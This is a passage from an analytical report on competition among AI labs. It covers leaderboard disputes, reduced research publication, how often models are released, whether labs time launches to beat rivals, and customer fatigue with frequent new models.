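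The two sides also argued about who benefits from the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, and fully open-source models only 8.9%. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defines "open", because the study counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, and the two categories total 38.6%.

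In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding LMArena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that the test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that a lab could gain from training for this kind of comparison, but it didn't measure how much research effort labs devote to it. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its models on LMArena, and LMArena had an interest in defending its reputation.

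Developers can have legitimate reasons to enter many models in a ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that a small model with no chance of coming first overall might still be the best of its size or price. But developers can also use extra entries to manipulate rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of a carefully chosen second model could raise a model's rank, typically by one to seven places and in one case from 19th to 4th.

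### What labs no longer publish

Competition also discourages labs from sharing what they learn. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and the main sources of training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

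Google DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, which interviewed seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had made papers harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage in which one researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

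Six months is a long time in a market where open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back papers that made its own models look weak, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such results would help customers and safety researchers as well as competitors. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research.

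AI companies now normally keep details of their training secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of AI developers, found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes falling transparency, but the index had added new questions and companies that year, so its editions aren't fully comparable. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored above average on the index. Their customers may demand more information before they buy, in which case competition also encourages some disclosure.

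Rival labs can learn a good deal by hiring each other's staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the company Zeki on the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a leader of Google's Gemini work, left for OpenAI in June. DeepMind has tried to slow such moves by making some employees wait up to a year before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

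Strict publication rules may drive some researchers away, as Zeki suggests, but they are unlikely to be the main reason researchers left DeepMind, because Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their training methods largely secret. Both could offer shares that might rise sharply when the companies went public.

Universities benefit much less from these staff moves than rival labs do. They depend on papers and open-weight models, and most open-weight models come without the data and code needed to repeat their training. A detailed publication, such as DeepSeek's paper on R1, can therefore help them a lot. Secrecy probably slows academic research more than it slows the leading labs. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had been urging academics to publish more openly in response to the labs' retreat from open publication.

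### Is company research narrower?

The most direct evidence predates ChatGPT. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) compared the range of topics in papers posted online. Companies concentrated on fewer topics than universities and public institutions did, and especially on language, computer vision and information retrieval. The variety of AI research as a whole had stopped growing and might have begun to shrink.

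Elite American universities that worked closely with companies also did fairly narrow research, while smaller universities seemed to help preserve variety. Company money may have drawn the elite universities toward the same topics, or companies may have chosen partners who already worked on them. The study counted only papers, and companies now keep so much of their research secret that a similar count today could make it look narrower than it is.

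LeCun thinks the industry has become too narrow. According to NYU Courant (2026), the institute where he teaches, he has warned that the heavy focus on large language models could lead to a dead end, and he wants more work on systems that understand the physical world. If he is right, several labs could spend enormous sums on the same mistake. His new company is based on this view, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument.

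But profitable companies have also paid for research that few investors would have funded. LeCun could do research at Facebook without immediate pressure to make a profitable product, and he told the *Financial Times* that money "was clearly not going to be a problem", according to *Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026). Google supported DeepMind for years before AlphaFold predicted protein structures well enough to earn two DeepMind researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google's advertising profits allowed it to wait that long, which is close to Schumpeter's argument for large firms.

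Even a well-funded lab can shift away from long-term research. In March 2026, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* called Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, the only major lab leader who did not have to worry about the bill. Yet DeepMind had increasingly organized itself around Gemini, and some researchers told Nolan that this was displacing open-ended science. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left the company. DeepMind could still afford open-ended research, so competition for Gemini's customers explains the change better than a shortage of money.

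The change has been only partial. DeepMind reassigned most of the AlphaFold authors within about a year, some to Gemini but others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and drug discovery. DeepMind also added expertise in robotics and machine learning for science, according to Zeki's data.

Some of the researchers who left have raised money to pursue their own alternatives. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence in 2026 with $1.1 billion from investors. With so much money available, investors can fund unusual ideas as well as copies of the leading product, at least when the person proposing them is already famous.

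## How often do labs release new models?

OpenAI and Anthropic now release a new leading model about every two months, compared with every four months or longer in 2023. Models that set a new record for capability arrive about every seven weeks, and that interval has changed little since 2024. The total number of new models has grown much faster, because more companies build them and most companies sell several versions of each.

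### What counts as a release

Counts of model releases in the first quarter of 2026 range from about 12 to 255. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, counted a dozen or so "substantive" frontier releases. LLM Stats, a website that tracks models, counted 255 "frontier-class" ones, according to AI Sustained's *Issue 003* (2026). Epoch AI lists only 17 because it leaves out models it hasn't scored on its capabilities index. Digital Applied also described about three meaningful launches a week, or about 39 a quarter, which doesn't match its own count of a dozen or so.

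Counts of model releases differ largely because some people count each variant separately. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in a standard version, a Pro version that does more computing for each answer, and two smaller, cheaper versions called Mini and Nano. Someone could reasonably count this as one release or four.

Point releases are harder to classify, because version numbers don't reliably show which updates have a new base model. GPT-5.3 looks like a small update to GPT-5.2, but it probably came with a new base model, since OpenAI's pretraining scores began to improve quickly then. SwiftAlerts says its *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) excludes point releases, but it still counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as major models.

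A count that leaves out smaller models can also leave out a lab's best one. Counts of flagships would normally skip Flash, Google's faster, cheaper line. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, scores 157 on Epoch's index, compared with 155 for Google's newest Pro model at the time, released in February.

The count also depends on whether limited access qualifies as a release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Epoch's list of dated releases omits it, and the first model of that class on the list is Claude Fable 5, from 9 June. Counting each name as a separate model can also inflate the total. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released together in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

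### Counts of all releases

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted the flagship text and reasoning models of seven labs, including Chinese ones. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* counted all public frontier language models from ten labs. Keenable seems to have compiled its list with a one-sentence request to an AI tool, so some entries may be wrong. The table compares these counts with the number of models that took first place on Epoch's index.

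| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto: flagships, seven labs | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 |
| Keenable: all frontier language models, ten labs | 21 | 55 | 84 | not given |
| Epoch AI: new record on the index | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The total number of models released each month may have stopped growing. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) found that the major labs had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with no upward or downward trend by August. Tunguz counted many more variants than Segreto did, so flagship releases may have become more frequent while the total stayed flat.

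SwiftAlerts found that by June 2026 Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate of major releases and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek had not accelerated. It wrongly said that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and Epoch scores it only about two points below Google's best model at the time.

### Gaps between one lab's models

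Following a single lab avoids the effect of new companies entering the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The gaps between these releases were 56, 28 and 49 days, an average of 44. GPT-5.3 Codex was mainly a programming model, and without it the gaps are 84 and 49 days.

The next table shows the same calculation for all three labs, using Epoch's dates up to mid-August 2026. For Anthropic, it compares Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 in 2023 with the Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 5. For Google, it tracks the numbered Gemini Pro models.

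| Lab | First gap from a 2023 model, in days | Gaps from late 2025 to August 2026, in days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 237 or 317 | 56, 28, 49, 77 |
| Anthropic | 133 | 73, 70, 42, 57 |
| Google | 153 | 93, then at least 175 |

OpenAI has two figures in the first column because it introduced a preview of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, while Epoch dates the model to January 2024. With either date, the gaps between OpenAI's releases became much shorter, but they have grown since the spring of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came 77 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers 56 days later, on 3 September.

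The time between Anthropic's flagship releases depends on which models count as flagships. Fable 5, which is more capable than the Opus models of that time, came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, so including it makes Anthropic look faster. For earlier years, counting only Opus models would make Anthropic's releases look less frequent than they were. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4 came out 448 days apart, but Anthropic's best models for most of that time were Sonnet models.

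Google has not clearly sped up its releases. The gaps between its Pro models, after the first gap in the table and before the last, were 267, 54 and 232 days. But Google released three new Flash models between May and August 2026, the last two 23 days apart, so it may have moved its effort to Flash, its cheaper line.

### The fall from 37.5 days to 11

According to a widely repeated figure, the median gap between American frontier releases fell from 37.5 days in 2023 to 11 days in early 2026. It is unclear who first calculated this or which models they included, but Epoch's dates give a similar result. Its list for 2023 has seven main models from American labs (LLaMA, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 2, Llama 2, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro), with a median gap of 38.5 days. From February to early June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released eleven main models, with a median gap of 10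 days.

The time between one release and the next, counting all labs together, can shrink even if no lab releases models more often. Suppose three labs each release a model every 90 days, with their dates evenly spread. Customers then see a new model every 30 days. If three more labs join on the same schedule and all six labs' dates are evenly spread, customers see one every 15 days.

New labs made only a small difference in this case. xAI is the only one of the five labs without a 2023 model on Epoch's list, and leaving it out raises the 2026 median gap between releases from 10 days to 13. Most of the fall came from labs that already had models on the list in 2023, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, which made seven of the nine remaining models.

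The figure for 2023 is much less reliable, because it is based on only six gaps between releases. If we exclude LLaMA, which Meta at first gave only to researchers who applied for it, the median is 55 days. If we instead keep LLaMA and add the November preview of GPT-4 Turbo, the median is 22 days. American releases have certainly become more frequent, but the size of the change depends on one or two judgments about what to count in 2023.

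### New records and the size of each step

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, which is still the longest lead. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest, at a little over three months, according to Epoch. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by the summer of 2026 the top model had changed 17 times since GPT-4 lost the lead. In eight of those changes one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed between companies only nine times.

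The average time between records was 58 days from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to o1 in December, and 49 days from o1 to Fable 5 in June 2026. It fell only slightly over a period in which Segreto's yearly count of flagship models doubled. Most of the additional models did not advance the frontier, and many were not intended to.

More frequent releases also haven't brought larger improvements. Over the three OpenAI releases from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5, the score on Epoch's index rose by 2.9, 0.3 and 2.2 points. The 90% range for each of these scores is between three and six points wide, so the scores can't reliably distinguish one release from the one before it. By contrast, o1-mini and o1 together raised the record by nearly 13 points in the last months of 2024.

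Tunguz found a similar pattern on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best score jumped by at least three points about every three and a half months. At 20 models a month, the labs released about 70 models for each such jump.

### Sixteen Chinese models in a month

Ten leading Chinese companies released 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* says DeepSeek and Xiaomi led the group. According to *不聽美企喊放慢？*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, the count includes image and speech models but not products made by improving someone else's model. Several of the 16 were small, cheap models, which Chinese companies have been emphasizing because AI agents process so much text.

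NDTV compares this with at least 10 to 12 American models in the same month. The American count covers five labs and includes updates and variants, so the two counts measure different things. The American labs released more models per company, 2 to 2.4 compared with 1.6.

UDN also cites a longer series from BenchLM, a website that compares AI models. It shows that eight Chinese companies together released 2 language models in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third, while American companies released 59 over the nine months. The Chinese figure for the first quarter is almost certainly too low, because Epoch lists seven Chinese models from those months, including three from Alibaba. The jump from 2 to 17 therefore probably reflects gaps in BenchLM's records more than a change in how often Chinese labs released models, and the rise from 17 to 20 is modest.

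More Chinese companies are also building their own models. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares the newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to compete with OpenAI. The arithmetic of the 90-day example may matter more for Chinese labs than for American ones, because a newcomer's first model raises the national total even if DeepSeek and Alibaba keep their usual pace.

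### From finished training to release

Labs rarely disclose when a model finishes training, so outsiders can't measure the delay between training and release for most models. OpenAI did give a date for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Releases can become more frequent even if this delay doesn't shrink, because a lab can prepare several models at once.

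In a few cases, announcements allow a rough estimate of how far an unreleased model was ahead of public ones. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The best public model at the time of the announcement was OpenAI's o1, which scores 4.4 points lower than o3 on Epoch's index. That difference equals nearly four months of progress at the rate since late 2024. But OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it, so the difference in December may have been larger or smaller.

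Selected partners had Claude Mythos Preview at least 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, and were using it to find and fix security flaws. In June, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This suggests that a restricted model could do important work that public models could not, though the figures don't measure how large the difference was.

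No public series seems to track how far labs' internal models are ahead of their released ones. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, but much of what it saw remains private. The gap probably varies a lot from month to month, since it shrinks whenever a lab releases its best model and grows as the lab trains the next one. Release dates also miss models that never come out. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, then released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later.

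### After September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic released at least seven language models in September: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. That same month, several lab chiefs said publicly that AI development should slow down. The two companies released two models in October. Anthropic made Claude Haiku 5.5 generally available on the 7th, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on the 26th. They released three more by 17 November: Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

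September was an unusual month, so the drop from seven to two does not necessarily mean that releases are slowing. Epoch lists 18 models from the two companies between February and July 2026, or three a month. Five models in October and the first 17 days of November is about the same rate. OpenAI also began a wider rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October and released an image model on 4 November, which some counts would include.

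The gap between flagship releases grew at OpenAI and shrank at Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which was longer than OpenAI's gap in the spring, but the gap would have been shorter if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic took 84 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, then 69 days to reach Fable 5.2. These figures cover only two companies over a few weeks, and both had probably done much of the work on their November models before anyone called for a slowdown.

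Models have also kept setting records. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index, shows Fable 5.2 in first place in November with a score of 174. That score can't be compared directly with Fable 5's earlier 162, because Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models. GPT-4, for example, has 122 on Globaia's chart but had 126 in the September data.

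## Do labs time their releases to beat each other?

Labs sometimes time their releases to beat each other, though direct evidence is rare. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". More often, people infer a race from two launches that fall close together, but labs now release so many models that some launches would do so by chance.

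### When to stop improving a model

A lab with a nearly finished model can almost always make it better. Another week of training and fixing adds to what customers will pay, but a rival may launch during that week. The lab should wait as long as

gain from the week > chance that a rival launches first × loss from launching second

Suppose delaying a model's release by a week would add $20 million to its earnings, but launching after a rival would cost the lab $150 million. If the chance of a rival launching that week is 10%, the expected loss is $15 million and the lab should wait. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $30 million and it should release now. The break-even chance is about 13%.

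The loss is only the difference between what the lab would earn by releasing first and by releasing second, which may be much less than the model will earn in total. The gain from each extra week of waiting also shrinks as the lab fixes the worst problems. If four successive weeks would add $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, and the chance of a rival launching stays at 10% a week, the lab should wait three weeks and then release.

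The lab has to guess that chance from rumors, and its rivals have to guess about it the same way. Suppose two labs each hear that the other is almost ready, and each raises its estimate from 10% to 20%. Both release immediately, so neither gets a lead and each gives up $20 million of improvement. In 1985, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed that two firms in this kind of contest may keep moving earlier to get ahead of each other until going first is worth no more than going second.

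After a rival has launched, a lab has a reason to hurry, because it may lose customers every week until it has something comparable to offer. But few people will notice the launch of a model that is clearly worse than the rival's, so rivalry can also delay a release. The Information reported in April 2025 that Meta had put off Llama 4 at least twice, partly because the model did badly on reasoning and mathematics tests.

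A lab can also announce a model weeks before customers can use it, which gets the lab some of the attention of a launch and still leaves it time to improve the model.

### Claude, ChatGPT and Bard

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT existed and didn't release it. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research. It was wary of demonstrating new capabilities in public, and it began offering Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Anthropic was worried that a launch would make everyone else go faster. ChatGPT largely removed that reason to wait, because the race had started anyway. This is Anthropic's own account, and it is a flattering one. Anthropic was also a small company with few chips for serving customers, so it gave up less by waiting than OpenAI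 would have.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back may not have slowed OpenAI down. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's managers told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot quickly. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Unnamed people told the newspaper that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. *The Atlantic* later reported, also from unnamed people, that OpenAI had heard Anthropic was building one. If both reports are right, OpenAI released ChatGPT sooner partly because of a model that Anthropic was keeping off the market.

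*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath) reproduces texts from 2022 between two OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. The texts emerged from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had heard that Stability AI was about to publish a similar model, and Murati objected to responding by doing "everything to get this in a couple of weeks at any cost out." But in the same exchange, she argued for getting OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible to protect its lead.

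The texts are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders were at least discussing a rushed release in response to a rival. But Murati didn't name the model, and since Stability AI was known mostly for its image generator, she may well have meant an image model rather than a chatbot. Nothing in the exchange confirms that OpenAI changed a release date.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to launch something popular in the autumn of 2022. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. The two companies had been negotiating since the summer. The lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission, so they had a motive to emphasize financial pressure. ChatGPT was also free at first, though according to the filing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon urged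 Altman to sell a paid version.

Several former directors have said under oath that OpenAI's management didn't tell the board about ChatGPT's launch beforehand. Tasha McCauley agreed in her deposition that this was one of the incidents behind Altman's brief removal in 2023. Helen Toner testified that directors had not known about the launch, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" afterwards, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports. None of the three is neutral, since McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman and Zilis has four children with Musk.

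Still, their accounts agree. A hurried decision would explain why nobody told the board, but so would low expectations for ChatGPT. OpenAI presented it as a "research preview" and already sold similar technology to developers.

Google then had to respond to ChatGPT. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red", though its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not issued one. Pichai announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on an OpenAI model. The public could not sign up for Bard until 21 March, 43 days after the announcement.

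Google's advertisement included a wrong answer from Bard about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. An extra week before a release can matter a great deal if someone uses it to find such a mistake. Nadella said in an interview that week that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". His remark is better evidence of what Microsoft wanted than of why Google chose 6 February.

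### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had published the conference date weeks earlier, while OpenAI announced its own event only three days ahead, so OpenAI almost certainly knew about the conference when it chose the date. It is less clear whether the model itself came out any sooner. Customers could use GPT-4o for text almost immediately, but most subscribers did not get the conversational voice mode, the main attraction of the demonstration, until September.

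Altman's promise to pull releases forward after R1 is the clearest public statement by any lab chief that a rival changed his company's schedule. Investors were selling technology shares heavily that day, so he also had a reason to sound energetic. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later. Altman had written on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks, and it arrived exactly two weeks after he wrote that. Many people nonetheless took it for the answer to DeepSeek.

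Deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is a better candidate for a release that came early. OpenAI released it on Sunday 2 February, but had not announced a date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether it was moved up. The full o3 model came out 79 days after Altman's post. R1 may have had more influence on who could use OpenAI's models than on when they were released. On 23 January Altman said that free ChatGPT users, who had no reasoning model at the time, would get o3-mini.

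Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. In early December Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and told staff to put off projects such as advertising and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Fortune (2025) called it the first element of the company's counterattack. Only 23 days separate the two releases, so OpenAI can't have built the model in response to Gemini 3, and any effect was on the last few weeks of work.

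Accounts differ on whether competition determined when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay the model to improve it. If so, the executives faced the choice in the rule and decided that another week wasn't worth the risk. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but was not the reason it came out that week.

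Simo and the *Journal* could both be right, since executives might have refused a delay to keep a date they had set before Gemini 3. But Simo had an obvious interest in denying a rush. Fortune quotes Altman saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen", and an unnamed person told the magazine that Altman views a new competitor somewhat like a pandemic. Both remarks fit the *Journal*'s account, but they describe his general attitude, not what he decided about GPT-5.2.

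### The launches of 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other. Both companies wanted programmers to use the new models. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. If so, this is a very clear example of a lab moving a launch to beat a rival, here in a competition for that morning's headlines. It is also one of the least important examples, because 15 minutes is too short to make a model better or worse.

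A larger group of launches came in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 appeared within about 72 hours, according to News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026). OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 to selected partners, so the public launch date is weak evidence of when the model was ready.

In the first week of September, four labs launched models in three days. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Altman told CNBC that all the labs were speeding up, and that the week was busy partly because everyone was back from summer vacation, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC story. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, gave more weight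 to rivalry, saying that the labs were competing for shares of customers' budgets and kept reminding developers that they were innovating at least as fast as everyone else.

Altman and Abbasi may both be right about the general pace, but neither said that any of the four labs had moved its release date. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, which gave each a reason to want good news that autumn regardless of what the other was doing.

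On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of each other. xAI had just released Grok 4.7, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *AI Trung Quốc rơi vào “Khủng hoảng thừa* that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi was streaming the training of its MiMo-V2.6 model the same day.

OpenAI's timing is a little odd, because its own developer conference was only a week away and would have been a natural place to introduce Sol and Luna. OpenAI may have wanted to respond to Anthropic at once, or it may just have had too many launches planned for the conference. The second explanation would fit Altman's remark, reported by 新智元, that for the first time he could remember, OpenAI had too much to launch while it was preparing an event.

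### How many close launches would happen by chance?

Labs would sometimes launch models on the same day even if they paid no attention to each other. Suppose four labs each launch eight models a year on random days. There are six pairs of labs, and each pair has 64 (8 × 8) possible pairings of one lab's launch with the other's, for a total of 384. Each pairing has a 1 in 365 chance of falling on the same day, so about one a year would. About seven a year would fall within three days of each other, because the second launch could be on any of seven days.

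| Assumption | Same-day pairs a year | Pairs within three days |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs, eight launches each, any day | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Four labs, eight launches each, Tuesday to Thursday only | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Four labs, two launches each, any day | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Seven labs, eight launches each, any day | 3.7 | 26 |

If every lab doubles its launches, the expected number of same-day launches by chance quadruples. At the 2023 rate of about two launches per lab a year, a same-day pair would occur by chance roughly once in 15 years. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023. That pair is harder to explain by chance than any same-day pair of 2026, especially since both companies had been holding their models for months. But one pair proves little, and two companies can also choose the same day for unrelated reasons.

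Labs prefer to release on certain days of the week, which makes it more likely that two will release on the same day by chance. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on Thursdays. In the first nine months of 2026, there were at least three same-day pairs of releases among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 5 February, 2 September and 22 September. If four labs with eight launches each a year picked any day at random, the chance of three or more such pairs in nine months would be about 5%. If they launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, it would be 28%.

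The launches in the first week of September look much less like coincidence. With eight launches a year, each lab has about a 15% chance of launching in any given week. All four would launch in the same week by chance only about once in 34 years.

But people notice a group of launches first and then decide which labs belong to it. If someone follows eight labs that each launch something eight times a year, at least four of them should launch in the same week about once a year. The September week is more unusual than that, because it included four leading American labs, but it isn't a once-in-a-generation event.

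Summer vacations also help explain it. If each lab holds any model due in the last two weeks of August until the first week of September, its chance of launching in that week triples to 46%, and the chance that all four launch then rises from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 22.

Other shared dates also bring releases close together. Four Chinese companies released flagship models in the week before the Spring Festival holiday in 2026, according to 新智元. Companies also time launches for their developer conferences, although a rival can then choose the day before, as OpenAI did in 2024. Many labs buy the same generation of Nvidia chips at about the same time, so their largest training runs may start and finish in the same season. That could bring two launches into the same quarter, but is unlikely to bring them into the same afternoon.

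A launch close to a rival's major event can be a coincidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A lab with eight launches a year would have one within two days of any given date about 11% of the time by chance. To prove that a lab moved a launch because of a rival, someone would need to know the date the lab had planned before it learned of the rival's plans, and labs rarely publish that.

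### Customers who are tired of new models

Customers were struggling to keep up well before the crowded weeks of 2026. *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI’s rapid progress* (Lazzaro, September 2024) reported that the number of new models was causing confusion. After the four launches of September 2026, Zhen Lu, the chief executive of the AI start-up Runpod, said that "model fatigue" had become a real problem. He was excited by the new technology but thought that companies now had to keep attracting attention, IT之家 reports.

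Public attention to a launch doesn't last long. Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* describes people on Instagram who treated the launch of Fable 5.1 like a moon landing, then called GPT-6 Astra a watershed moment two days later. That is only one writer's feed, but if attention usually shifts within 48 hours, a lab gains little attention by launching a day or two before a rival.

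Some businesses now ignore most launches. Shagun Ohri, who runs the software company Thundercat, told Mint that her team asks which capability has materially improved and whether it makes their work better. Analysts cited by Soha say users in China increasingly respond only to real jumps in ability or large price cuts. The analysts also say that businesses already using AI care more about reliability, security and the cost of connecting a model to their systems than about a slightly higher score.

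Fatigue could give labs a reason to wait. If customers don't care about a rival's small upgrade, launching after it costs less. Suppose the loss in the earlier example falls from $150 million to $75 million. With a 20% chance that a rival launches first, the expected loss is $15 million, which is less than the $20 million gain from another week, so the lab should wait. It should release immediately only if that chance is above about 27%. An extra week is also worth more if it makes the upgrade big enough for people to notice.

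Lu's complaint suggests that fatigue could also have the opposite effect. If each launch gets attention for only a couple of days, a lab that wants to stay in the news needs more launches. Each launch makes customers a little more tired of every lab's models, but the lab that launches suffers only a small part of the harm.

Usage figures suggest that customers keep switching models even while they complain. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel, a web development platform, had a half-life of six weeks in November 2026, and that most of the platform's AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. Several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could change suppliers (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). If customers can leave that easily,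 a lab still loses money by launching late.

Some of the switching on Vercel is probably customers moving to a newer model from the same lab, though, which doesn't lose the lab any business. To estimate what a week's delay costs, a lab would need to know how many customers switched to another company and how many of them came back.

Many customers also choose a new model because it is cheap. Tunguz (2026) found that 84% of the text on OpenRouter went through models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these had 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. A lab competing for these customers probably has more to fear from a rival's price cut than from its launch date. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both charged less for their new models than for the ones they replaced.

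## Does the pressure to release shorten safety testing?

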